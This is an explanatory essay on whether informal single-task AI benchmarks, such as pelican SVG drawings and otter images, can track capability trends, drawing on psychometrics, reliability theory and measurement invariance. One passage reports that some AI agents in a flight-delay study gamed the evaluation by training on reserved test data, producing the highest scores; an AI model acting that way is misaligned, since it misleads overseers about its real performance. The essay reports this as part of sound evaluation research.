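# Rerunning one task on each new AI model: can informal benchmarks track capability trends?

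## What an informal fixed-task benchmark is and what it is asked to show

An informal fixed-task benchmark is one task, or a handful of tasks, that a person gives to each new AI model and judges without a formal protocol. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs trained on very large bodies of text that write text or code in reply to a prompt, the user's written request. A formal benchmark typically consists of hundreds of questions, with answers scored by a rule fixed in advance, whereas an informal one needs only a favourite prompt and someone to look at the result. Still, a person who repeats the task for a couple of years ends up with something that looks like a measurement, because successive models have done the same task and the results differ plainly from the first to the last. How much these results can show about the progress of AI depends on the task,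 how the person runs and judges it, and what conclusion they want to draw.

### The pelican series

One of the best-known examples comes from Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models. On 25 October 2024, in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) announced a benchmark consisting of the single prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He had already run it on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He chose the task because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no SVG files of pelicans on bicycles were in circulation that could have been in a model's training data.

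SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format for pictures. The file lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours, and a web browser draws them. One entry in the series, from a model that the French company Mistral released in June 2025, has a basket with a fish in it. In the file, the basket is a rectangle 25 units wide and 15 high, and the fish is a circle of radius 3 inside it. Willison enjoyed the attempt, though the detail doesn't quite work in the picture. To get a whole scene right, the model has to choose coordinates for the saddle, the pedals and the bird's feet so that they line up, without seeing the result.

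In his June 2025 conference talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison explained why he thinks the task is a good one. A text model "shouldn't be able to draw anything at all", but it can write code, and SVG is a kind of code. Bicycles are hard to draw, and most people who try it from memory cannot recall how the triangles of the frame fit together. Pelicans are also hard to draw, and they are the wrong shape for a bicycle, so the model has to invent a compromise. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, put one bicycle on top of another.

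A typical entry from 2025 contains the command that Willison typed, one picture, a few words of comment and often the cost. Willison noted that Mistral's Magistral Medium produced its drawing in 1,236 tokens (the word fragments that companies bill by) for 0.62 cents, and that OpenAI's o3-pro took 124 seconds. A version of Google's small Gemma 3n model drew a pelican that "looks a bit like a grey pig". Willison gives no marks and has no written scoring rule, but he keeps commenting on the same features: the shape of the frame, whether the feet reach the pedals, whether the legs are on either side of the frame, and the beak and its pouch.

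By the autumn of 2026, Willison was often making a grid of pelicans instead of a single picture. Newer models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and he has them draw a pelican at each level. In Google's Gemini 4 family, he recorded that Carbon took 4 minutes 11 seconds and cost 20.31 cents at its high setting, while the cheaper Hydrogen took 10 seconds and cost 2.25 cents at its low one. He usually puts one picture from each set in the post itself, often the one from the top setting. For Claude Fable 5.2, he showed "the best result I got", which came from the second-highest setting. The highest used up 128,000 tokens and returned no picture. On 20 November 2026, the pelican tag on his weblog held 161 posts, a few of them about a film scene or a music video.

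Willison briefly added numerical scores to the series for the June 2025 talk. He had 30 pelicans to rank and said he was too lazy to do it by eye, so he used a script to place them side by side in 500 pairings. GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, picked the better drawing in each. He then ranked the drawings with the Elo method, which is used in chess to turn wins and losses into ratings. The judging cost 18 cents. Willison thought the verdicts were pretty good, but said he should probably repeat the exercise with a better judge.

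Willison makes modest claims for the test, which he called "my deeply unscientific benchmark" in July 2026 in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Willison, 2026). To readers who suspect that companies train their models for it, he had replied in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025) that testing other creatures on other vehicles would expose this. In May 2026, after a model small enough to run on his laptop drew better than Claude Opus 4.7, he remarked in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) that "pelicans aren't everything" and judged that the test had outlived its usefulness. He still went on publishing pelicans and drawing conclusions from them. In October 2026 he wrote that the improvements between Meta's monthly releases were material, "at least in terms of drawing pelicans".

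### The otter series

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, came to his test by accident, as he recounts in *The recent history of AI in 32 otters*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing in June 2025. He was trying out an image generator over failing wifi on a flight with his daughter, whose favourite animal is the otter. He typed "otter on a plane using wifi". The pictures went viral, and he has reused the prompt ever since.

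For every image and video in the post, Mollick says he picks the best of the first four outputs. This is fair because every system gets four chances, but it makes them all look better than their typical output would. A generator that produces a decent otter 30% of the time will produce at least one in a batch of four about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76).

The longest run of pictures comes from Midjourney, a diffusion model, which starts from random static and refines the whole image at once over dozens of steps. In early 2022 it produced melted fur. By the end of that year it produced a visible otter with too many fingers and a strange keyboard. The 2023 otter was photorealistic, but the keyboard and the plane windows were still wrong. Lighting and positioning improved in 2024, and by 2025 Mollick calls the photorealism excellent.

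Mollick also includes several other otter tests. For language models that make images directly, patch by patch, he used a harder prompt, in which the otter's laptop screen shows software making a picture of an otter on a plane. For video generators, he added "on a computer" to the prompt. In a third variant, which resembles Willison's test, he asked language models to draw the otter in TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams that is very poorly suited to drawing animals. Researchers had famously taken an earlier TikZ drawing, a unicorn by OpenAI's GPT-4, as a sign of a "spark" of general intelligence. GPT-4's otter was less successful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, although it drew the otter literally on the plane, sitting on the wing. The 32 otters are therefore several short series, and only the Midjourney pictures use one prompt with one family of models over more than three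 years.

Mollick draws much bolder conclusions in One Useful Thing than Willison does from his pelicans. He calls the otter his "accidental benchmark for AI progress" and finds "rapid improvement across a wide range of AI capabilities". He also infers that open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, are often only months behind the best private ones. But he concedes that getting a good picture from a diffusion model still takes luck and trial and error.

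### The impossibility list and other repeated tests

Mollick also recommends a more systematic approach, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted in July. He advises people and organisations to keep an "impossibility list" of things that "AI can definitely not do today but which it can almost do", and to try the list again whenever a model changes. His example was a satisfying puzzle or mystery for the reader to solve. Unlike the otter test, a task on this list is finished once a model passes it, so the keeper builds up a record of when particular things became possible. Mollick thinks companies should go further and use validated tests, whereas no one has validated the otter test. In December 2024, as Willison recorded, he asked whether firms had assigned anybody to run that week's new models through "internal, validated, firm-specific benchmarks".

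In another such test, a blogger asks a model whether each of many points on the globe is land or water, then plots the answers as a map. Willison likes it because, as with his pelicans, the results are easy to compare at a glance. He has also added a second prompt of his own for the newest models, which asks for an animation of Yonkers, a city just north of New York, standing up as a giant robot and stomping around its neighbours.

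### Why people keep such tests

New models arrive faster than anyone can study them. Willison counted 30 significant releases in the six months before his June 2025 talk. By his count, the best model changed five times in November 2025. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) noted that two rival models had come out in the week before Claude Opus 4.5. People who need to choose a model soon will take a rough answer now rather than wait a year for a careful one.

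Distrust of official scores is another motive. Willison told the same audience in June that he was "beginning to lose trust in the leaderboards". The journalist Benj Edwards, whom Willison (2024) quoted, had complained a year earlier that benchmarks miss the subjective experience of using a model, and suggested the word "vibemarking" for measuring it. Edwards had in mind sites such as Chatbot Arena, where large numbers of users vote between two anonymous answers, so the word covers more than one person's judgment, but the complaint about benchmarks is the same. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, and hardly anyone who reads those figures has seen the questions or could say what the one-point difference means. Readers can see for themselves when a drawing shows a pelican with its feet in the air.

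Informal benchmarks can also be much cheaper to run. Artificial Analysis, which runs a standard set of tests on new models, spent $2,407 testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Willison paid 17 cents for the same model's pelican at the high setting, about one fourteen-thousandth as much.

### Four claims

People use these series to support four claims, and the claims need very different amounts of evidence.

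1. The task claim: this model can now do this task.
2. The comparison claim: this model is better than that one.
3. The trend claim: models in general are improving.
4. The rate claim: they are improving at a certain speed, or speeding up.

The task claim is the most modest, and a single run can largely establish it. One good pelican shows that a model can draw one, but not how often it would do so again, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to rely on it. The claims in an impossibility list are almost all task claims.

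A comparison on a fixed task can be a narrow claim about the outputs or a wider claim about the models. Willison wrote in November 2026 that the pelicans from Gemini 4 Neon "do look better than Hydrogen and worse than Carbon". He was describing the drawings, but most readers want to know which model to pay for, so they will read this as a claim about the models. The narrow claim needs enough runs to rule out luck. The wider claim also needs some reason to think that skill at this drawing goes along with skill at other things.

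To support the trend claim, the task has to represent many others, and the models tested have to represent models in general. Mollick's claim about a "wide range of AI capabilities" is of this kind. It may well be true, and there is a great deal of other evidence for it, but a reader who accepts it on that evidence has learned little from the otter test.

The claim about rate needs the most evidence. In One Useful Thing, Mollick compares a video from the best generator of July 2024 with one that Google's Veo 3 made less than a year later, and takes the pair to show "just how fast AI is accelerating". Two videos can show a change between two dates, but acceleration is a change in the speed of change, so showing it takes at least three dates and a scale on which the steps are comparable. The pictures don't establish whether the step from melted fur to a visible otter is larger or smaller than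 the step from there to a photorealistic one. A remark of Mollick's from November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), stretches the method further. Three years earlier, a machine's poem about otters had impressed people, and "less than 1,000 days later" he was debating statistics with an AI agent that had built its own research environment. This is a reasonable description of how fast things have felt, but it doesn't measure the rate of progress because the task changed between the two dates.

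### The vocabulary of testing

Examiners faced the same difficulties when testing people, and psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other mental traits, supplies the terms. A single question or task in a test is an item. An informal fixed-task benchmark is usually a test with one item, like a mathematics exam that consists of the same sum every year. Willison makes similar distinctions for a small testing tool he described in July 2026. A task is the specific challenge, a run is the record of one attempt at it by a model with particular settings, and a grader evaluates the result. Separating the three is useful because errors in any of them can affect a series of results.

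The examiner wants to know the test-taker's latent ability, which nobody observes directly. The examiner infers it from the answers, or from the pelican drawings, and it would also show in answers to questions that were never asked. For the pelican series, the latent ability could be skill at drawing in SVG, skill at writing code in general, or something as broad as intelligence. We can't tell which from the drawings, and what a good drawing means depends heavily on which ability we assume it reflects.

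How far the inference can go depends on reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test takers rather than noise. If one model's pelicans differ from run to run about as much as two models' pelicans differ from each other, reliability is low, and a ranking based on one drawing per model is mostly luck. Validity is how well the evidence supports a given interpretation of a score, so the same drawings can be good evidence of SVG skill but poor evidence of which model will make the best research assistant. A test can be reliable without being valid for its intended purpose. Willison has used pelicans to guess which company's model was behind an anonymous preview, because each family of models has a recognisable style. Such a consistent style is easy to detect but isn't evidence of which family draws better.

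The link between ability and success on an item has a standard form in item response theory, a family of models of how test-takers answer. In a common version, the chance that a taker of ability θ passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a taker passes half the time, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises near b. The curve is S-shaped, steep near b and nearly flat far above or below it. The units of θ are arbitrary.

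If "draws an acceptable pelican" is an item with b = 1 and a = 2, five successive models with abilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have chances of passing of 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. Someone who looked only at the pelicans would see rapid progress over the first three models and then almost none, although ability rose at a constant pace. With a less discriminating item, say a = 0.5, the first three chances would be 38%, 50% and 62%, and one drawing from each model would hardly distinguish them. The arithmetic also partly supports the impossibility list, because tasks that models can almost do have difficulties just above current ability, where the curve is about to turn steep and an improvement is most likely to show.

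These values of a and b are invented, and real ones can't be estimated from a single item. Psychometricians estimate them from many takers' answers to many items. A person with one task sees only passes and failures, which in the formula depend on the difference between θ and b. When a new model draws a good pelican where its predecessor drew a grey pig, its ability may have risen, or the item may have become easier for that model in particular, for instance because its training data included many pelicans on bicycles. The drawing would look the same in either case.

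## How little one task and one run can settle

When a new model draws a good pelican where its predecessor drew a grey pig, it may also just have been lucky, with no change in ability or in the task. One model may have given a better or worse answer than it usually does, or the task may happen to suit one model more than the other. The people who choose tasks and pass on results may also, without meaning to mislead, pick cases in which luck favoured the newer model. Running the same task many times averages out the good and bad answers, but it doesn't correct for how the task and the results were chosen.

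### Chance between runs

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early pick affects everything after it. In an SVG drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, for example, once the back wheel's height is set, the frame and the bird have to fit around it. The same model can therefore draw a tidy pelican in one run and a heap of circles in the next.

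If a model passes a pass-or-fail task in a single run, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate, meaning the share of passes in an endless series of runs, is about 2.5% to 100%. If it fails, the interval is 0% to about 97.5%. Ten passes in ten runs raise the lower end to 69%, which is much more informative but still far from showing that the model always passes.

Comparing two models takes more runs. Suppose one passes 40% of the time and the other 70%, a difference most people would notice in daily use. With one run each, only the better model passes in 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.6), the two tie in 46%, and only the weaker model passes in 12%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional test at the 5% level requires about 42 runs of each model. Halving the gap roughly quadruples that number.

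Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put a viral trick question to each model once and then ten more times. The user wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and the model has to say whether to walk or drive. On the single run, 11 models gave the right answer, which is to drive, but only five of those were right in all ten later runs. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and then wrong all ten times, while GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong the first time and then right six times out of ten. Yet the number of right answers per round hardly changed, from 11 in the single round to an average of 10.6 in the later ten (106 out of 530). One run of each model therefore gave a good estimate of how many models could handle the question, but did not reliably identify which ones.

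In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task over 584 runs. They gave it to AI agents, each made up of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and limits. The agent had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the improved program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw. They ran six pairings of harness and model 52 times each. The six average scores differed by at most 0.0095, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing, 0.0107.

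They then switched to a larger model from the same family. Over roughly 150 runs of each, the larger model did better by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors, so the improvement is almost certainly real. Yet in a comparison of one run each, the smaller model would have won 28% of the time. Their rule of thumb for the number of runs needed per model is 16 × (standard deviation / gap)², or about 21 here. Telling two harnesses apart on the same model would have taken between 39 and 113 runs of each.

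These runs also show the effect of keeping the best of several attempts, as Mollick does with his otters. The larger model had a median score of 0.7482 on a single attempt, while the smaller model had a median of 0.7473 when the best of three attempts was kept. Giving the old model three attempts and the new one only one can therefore hide almost all of a real improvement, and doing the reverse would make it look roughly twice as large.

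Chance affects scores less on benchmarks with hundreds of tasks, but they still vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks tokens. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. Each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at a temperature of 0, when the software should always pick the most likely token, because small rounding differences in the computation can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

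The standard deviations were around 1.5 points for scores averaged over 500 tasks. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation for a typical single task is √500 times as large, or about 34 points. One combination solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. On about 37% of the tasks, then, the five attempts were a mixture of successes and failures, and anyone using one of those tasks as their regular test would have seen the result change from run to run.

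*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of models centred on Arabic, records three runs of each model on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The benchmarks that varied most tended to be small ones with 100 or 180 questions, whereas the pelican test has only one. Measuring the noise on one model also doesn't establish how much the next will have, since *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found that stability varies with the complexity of the task and the capability of the model.

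### Why fifty runs of one task are not worth fifty tasks

Chance is unlikely to explain some of the car wash results. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered correctly in seven of ten runs, while its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, each failed all ten. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and cheaper model, was right in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in only four. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, which may partly explain these results. More runs would only have confirmed the odd order, and someone relying on this test alone would have confidently concluded that OpenAI's models were getting worse.

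Statisticians call this an interaction between model and task. Success depends partly on the model's general ability and partly on how well the particular task suits it. The item response formula in the previous section omits this interaction. In that formula, each item has a fixed difficulty and discrimination, so a model of higher ability has a better chance on every item, and enough runs of any one item would rank the models correctly.

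Real models don't rank in the same order on every task. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy did better on adjective order and Smaug on logical deduction with three objects. Some differences have even less to do with skill. Two versions of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, had nearly equal scores on a task about humorous misspellings, but one was about 30 points ahead when the correct option was A and the other about 35 points ahead when it was C.

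To describe such patterns, Luo and colleagues use a formula with an extra term:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ + β − d

Here θ is ability, as before, β is the easiness of the question, and d is the distance between the model and the question on a map fitted to all the answers. Two models with the same θ can lie at different distances from the same question. With only one question, a person can't tell a short distance from high ability, however often they repeat the run.

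Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, draws the same distinction in terms of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the test containing these questions rather than other equally suitable ones. Averaging over runs reduces only the prediction noise. Repeated runs are still well worth doing on whole benchmarks, where Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger of the two when comparing pairs of models. But a benchmark also averages data noise over hundreds of questions, which a single question can't do. This is why METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, resamples tasks as well as runs for its confidence intervals.

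However, Wang notes that data noise doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the particular questions being tested. For a person who needs only drawings of pelicans on bicycles, many runs of that one task are the right test.

For wider claims, test makers have long had a formula for how much extra items help. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it independently in 1910. If r is the average correlation between two items across test-takers, a test with k such items has a reliability of

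kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, a single item has a reliability of 0.2, ten items have 0.71 and fifty have about 0.93. If scores follow a bell curve, the single item would put two randomly chosen models in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the fifty items would do so about 91% of the time.

The Spearman-Brown formula counts items and does not treat repeated runs separately. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a book in 1972, handles both. It splits the variation in scores into parts: lasting differences between models (σ²_M), the interaction between model and task (σ²_MT), and chance between runs (σ²_R). Differences in difficulty that affect every model equally drop out, because they don't change the order. With t tasks and n runs of each, the reliability of a ranking is

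σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/t + σ²_R/(tn))

More runs shrink only the chance term, while more tasks shrink both the chance and interaction terms. Suppose that lasting differences make up 20% of the variation, the interaction 30% and chance 50%, so that one run of one task again has a reliability of 0.2. These shares are invented, but they show how much reliability depends on whether the effort goes into more runs or more tasks.

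| Tasks | Runs of each task | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.93 |

Even unlimited runs of the one task would not get past 0.40. A person who runs each model only once can't work out the shares from their own results, because a surprising result could come from luck or from interaction. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) says that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

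Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated these shares for language models in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, by fitting statistical models of this kind to published results of AI agents. On nine benchmarks, the reliability for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness was between 0.94 and 0.99. For ranking the models themselves across harnesses, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised this second reliability by at most 0.10, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from having tried only two or three harnesses. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of taking them from one, raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Because variety matters this much, five similar tasks, such as drawing animals on vehicles, may be little more informative than one.

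A smaller analysis in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) covered safety instead of capability, using a handful of models, four harnesses and four benchmarks. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variation, and the reliability was 0.25. With so few models, the interval around that reliability estimate runs from 0 to 0.88, which excludes very few values, but the result is consistent with the larger study's finding that rankings change with the test.

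*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extends the car wash question to 1,145 problems in which numbers and practical details distract from an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered the original question correctly ten times out of ten in Wunderlich's test, but on the wider set it avoided the trap 44.5% of the time. The comparison is harsh because Wu and colleagues kept the problems that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it had solved. Still, ten correct answers to the original question did not show that the model had stopped making this kind of mistake.

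### Tasks that begin with a failure

People who keep informal tests often choose tasks in much the same way, though less deliberately. They almost always adopt a task because the current model has just failed at it in an amusing or annoying way.

If a model passes a task 30% of the time, a user who tries it once may see it fail and record the task as something AI can't do. If the next model is no better, it also has a 30% chance of passing. Of a hundred users who recorded a failure and try the task once on the new model, about 30 will report that it can do what the old one could not. None can report a decline, because every record starts with a failure. If each user gives the new model four tries and keeps the best result, about 76 will report progress.

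This is regression to the mean. An unusually bad result is partly bad luck, which doesn't usually repeat. The effect is weaker the more times the old model failed. If any pass rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after n failures and no passes is 1/(n + 2). An equally able successor then has a 33% chance of passing after one recorded failure, 14% after five and 8% after ten.

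Mollick's advice on the impossibility list partly guards against this. In the passage that Willison quoted, the list is for things that people's "experiments have shown" AI can't do, and one bad answer isn't enough to show that. But a model will probably succeed occasionally on tasks that AI can almost do, so a careless list of such tasks will lead to many false breakthroughs.

Makers of formal benchmarks also select questions that models fail. To make the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* hard enough to be useful, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. This is reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. But it puts the models used as a filter at a disadvantage, which may account for part of a later model's lead over them. Adding more questions doesn't remove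 the problem, because every question has gone through the same filter.

Rerunning the old model on the chosen tasks would correct for its bad luck, but the tasks would still be its weak spots. A rival of equal general ability has weak spots elsewhere, so it will tend to do better on these tasks. A test built from the rival's failures would have favored the old model instead.

In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) used published data to show how chance can make a selection rule look useful. The data came from SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares agents with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts. Each comparison used at most three runs with the skill and three without. In 823 of 1,421 comparisons, the agent failed every run without the skill, so its score could only stay the same or rise. Zhang and Long tested a rule that uses the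 score without the skill to decide whether to load the skill. The rule seemed to add 2 to 3 points on the recorded runs. It also seemed to add 4 to 7 points after they randomly shuffled the "with" and "without" labels, which removed any real effect of the skills. Both estimates used the same noisy scores to make the choice and to measure its benefit. They found no significant gain on runs that had not been used to make the choice.

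### Which results people pass on

Picking out the best result after the runs are finished also introduces bias. If ten equally good models each make one drawing, and quality follows a bell curve, the best of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical drawing, purely by luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same bias in leaderboards, where ranking by score selects for luck as well as ability, even if nobody has cheated and every model has had one fair run. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports consistently inflated scores when researchers try several configurations and publish the best one's score.

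The most striking result may be wrong because of luck or because the run broke the rules. In the flight-delay task, ten of the 312 runs in the main study broke the rules on data, for example by training on records reserved for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores. Someone who shared only the best run would have shared one that broke the rules, and readers could not have told from the score.

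Selective reporting can also create a false impression of progress. Suppose 1,000 users each have a different task, not chosen because a model had failed it, and both the old and the new model pass each task 30% of the time. If each user runs each model once, about 210 will see a failure turn into a pass, another 210 will see a pass turn into a failure, and 580 will see no change. "It can suddenly do my task" makes a better post than "it still can't", and if only the first group posts, everyone else will read 210 independent reports of progress even though the new model is no better at any of the tasks. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) describes a formal version of this problem, in which someone with results on many datasets reports only a subset chosen to make a new method look good.

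It is hard to say how strongly this filter affects AI anecdotes, because there is no record of the tests that nobody posts. The filter can also hide progress. The car wash question became popular because well-known models got it wrong, and a reader who sees mostly failures of that kind may conclude that nothing has improved.

### When one task is strong evidence

A few runs of each model can still give strong evidence about one task if the older model always fails and the newer one always passes, and that is useful to somebody who needs the task done. In Wunderlich's ten-run test, Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong every time and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was right every time. If two models have the same pass rate, whatever it is, the chance of ten failures from one and ten passes from the other is at most (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. With five runs each, the chance is at most one in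 1,024, but with a single run each it can be as high as one in four.

Occasionally even one run is enough. Wang points out that if a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object to a sample size of one. A single success is strong evidence of an ability if a model without it would be very unlikely to succeed. If a weak model would succeed once in 1,000 tries and a strong one every second time, one success multiplies the odds in favour of the strong model by 500. If the two rates are 30% and 60%, it only doubles them. But a failure on an important open problem is very weak evidence, since almost everyone expected it.

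A drawing also gives more information than a pass or a fail. Wang says a few hard interview questions can reveal a lot because interviewers look at how the candidate reached the answer. Similarly, a viewer can check whether the bicycle's frame closes and the rider's feet reach the pedals. These details shouldn't count as separate trials, though, because one badly placed wheel can spoil all of them.

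A crowd of users can add much more information if they report disappointing results too. If the new model in the example of the 1,000 users passes 40% of the time instead of 30%, about 280 users will see a failure turn into a pass, and 180 will see the reverse. If everyone reports, that difference is more than four standard errors from zero, so the crowd can detect an improvement that no single user could. If only the happy users report, readers see 280 success stories instead of the 210 expected with no improvement, and they can't tell whether the model improved. The users also need different tasks. A thousand people who all ask for the same pelican are running one task a thousand times, and with the shares assumed in the table, the reliability of their combined verdict would still be no higher than 0.40.

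## Whether the task measures the same thing in each new model

Suppose repeated runs of the pelican prompt leave no doubt that this year's model draws better than last year's. Concluding that the new model has more of some ability, such as skill at writing code that draws pictures, requires assuming that the drawing depends on that ability in the same way in both models. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance. They have tested for it between sexes, language groups and generations of people, and it often fails between generations.

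### What invariance requires

Let X be a score, θ the taker's ability and g the group the taker belongs to, for example a generation of models. Measurement invariance holds if

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

for every ability and every group, where F is the distribution of scores. Once an examiner knows a taker's ability, learning the group should not change the score the examiner expects. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take this definition from the psychometrician William Meredith and apply it to AI. It allows the groups to differ in ability by any amount. It forbids only a difference in score between equally able takers. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, give the example of a mathematics test in which one of three parts also requires good language skills. A group with weaker language skills will score lower on it than its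 mathematics deserves.

For a single pass-or-fail item, invariance means that the S-shaped curve linking ability to the chance of passing is the same in both groups. If the curves differ, equally able takers from the two groups have different chances of passing, which is called differential item functioning (DIF). The invented pelican item from the first section has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, so an old model of ability 1 passes it half the time. If something about the new generation lowers the difficulty to 0 for its models, a new model of ability 1 passes 88% of the time, the same rate as an old model of ability 2.

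A shift in difficulty is called uniform DIF because it favours the same group at every level of ability. A change in discrimination produces non-uniform DIF, which can raise the pass rate for some members of a group and lower it for others. If discrimination fell from 2 to 0.5 while difficulty stayed at 1, the pass rate would rise from 12% to 38% for a model of ability 0 and fall from 88% to 62% for a model of ability 2.

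For scores on a continuous scale, psychometricians usually work with a factor model:

x = τ + λθ + ε

The intercept τ is the expected score of a taker whose ability is 0. The loading λ is how many points each extra unit of ability adds. The remainder ε contains luck and any skill that only this task requires. Invariance has levels, each adding a condition to the one before.

| Level | What the generations share | What someone may compare |
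|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same tasks reflect the same abilities | The kinds of ability, but not the amounts |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | Gaps between models within one generation with gaps within another |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ | The average ability of one generation with that of another |
| Strict | Also the spread of ε | Whole distributions of scores at a given ability |

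Claiming that models are improving means comparing averages across generations, which requires equal intercepts. Researchers often don't check them. Wicherts and Dolan report that only 27 of 110 invariance studies published in psychology journals in 2005 tested the intercepts. Their example was the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children. An earlier team had found similar loadings for immigrant and majority children and concluded that the test had little bias. Wicherts and Dolan added the intercepts to the analysis and found severe bias. Similar loadings can't rule out such bias, because a test can rank the children within each group sensibly and still score everyone in one group a fixed number of points too low.

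### The precedent of rising IQ scores

Psychologists have already dealt with rising scores on the same tests. Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the 20th century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Young Dutch men who took the military's test in 1982 scored about 20 points higher than those who took it in 1952. If the test measured intelligence in the same way in both years, the average conscript in 1952 would have been far less intelligent than the average conscript in 1982, which many psychologists found hard to believe.

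A factor model can be used to check whether gains come from a rise in one underlying ability. If they do, each part of the test should gain in proportion to its loading. Suppose three subtests have loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. If ability rises by 5 units, they should gain 5, 4 and 2.5 points. If the third gains 8 points instead, the extra 5.5 must have another cause, perhaps that schools began to teach that kind of puzzle.

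In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues ran this kind of check on five data sets. Three were Dutch: the Wechsler test for adults from 1967 to 1999, the Differential Aptitude Test from 1984 to 1995, and the RAKIT from 1982 to 1993. The other two came from published studies of score gains in Estonia and Denmark. They concluded that invariance between the generations was "untenable". Some but not all subtests showed uniform bias, so people of equal ability from different generations had different expected scores on them.

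Scores can therefore rise without a rise in the ability behind them. The result rules out reading the whole gain as a gain in intelligence, but part of it may still be one, and the subtests without bias are the natural place to look for that part.

Later studies extended this finding. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* reports that the failure occurs even at the level of single items. Even when all the items in a test look alike, their content can be used to predict which ones will show the largest gains. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compared samples of the Austrian population from 2005, 2011 and 2018, totalling about 1,400 people. Scores rose, but the correlations between different abilities weakened, possibly because people had become more specialised. If models are changing in a similar way, the quality of a model's pelican will predict its other abilities less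 well each year, even as those abilities improve.

### One prompt, several ways to answer it

Successive AI models may do the same task in quite different ways, whereas two generations of people taking a test at least have the same kind of brain. For example, when asked whether 17,077 is prime, one model may answer from memory or guess because the number looks prime. Another may write out its reasoning and try dividing by the 31 primes below 131, which is enough because 131² is larger than 17,077. A third may write and run a line of code. All three may correctly answer "yes", but the task would then measure recall or guesswork in the first model, arithmetic in the second and knowing when to use a computer in the third.

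In the factor model, the item now loads on a different ability, so even the configural level fails. A person who reran the question on each model would see only that the answers got better. Contamination, where the task or its answer is in a model's training data, also causes this problem, because the item then measures recall instead of reasoning.

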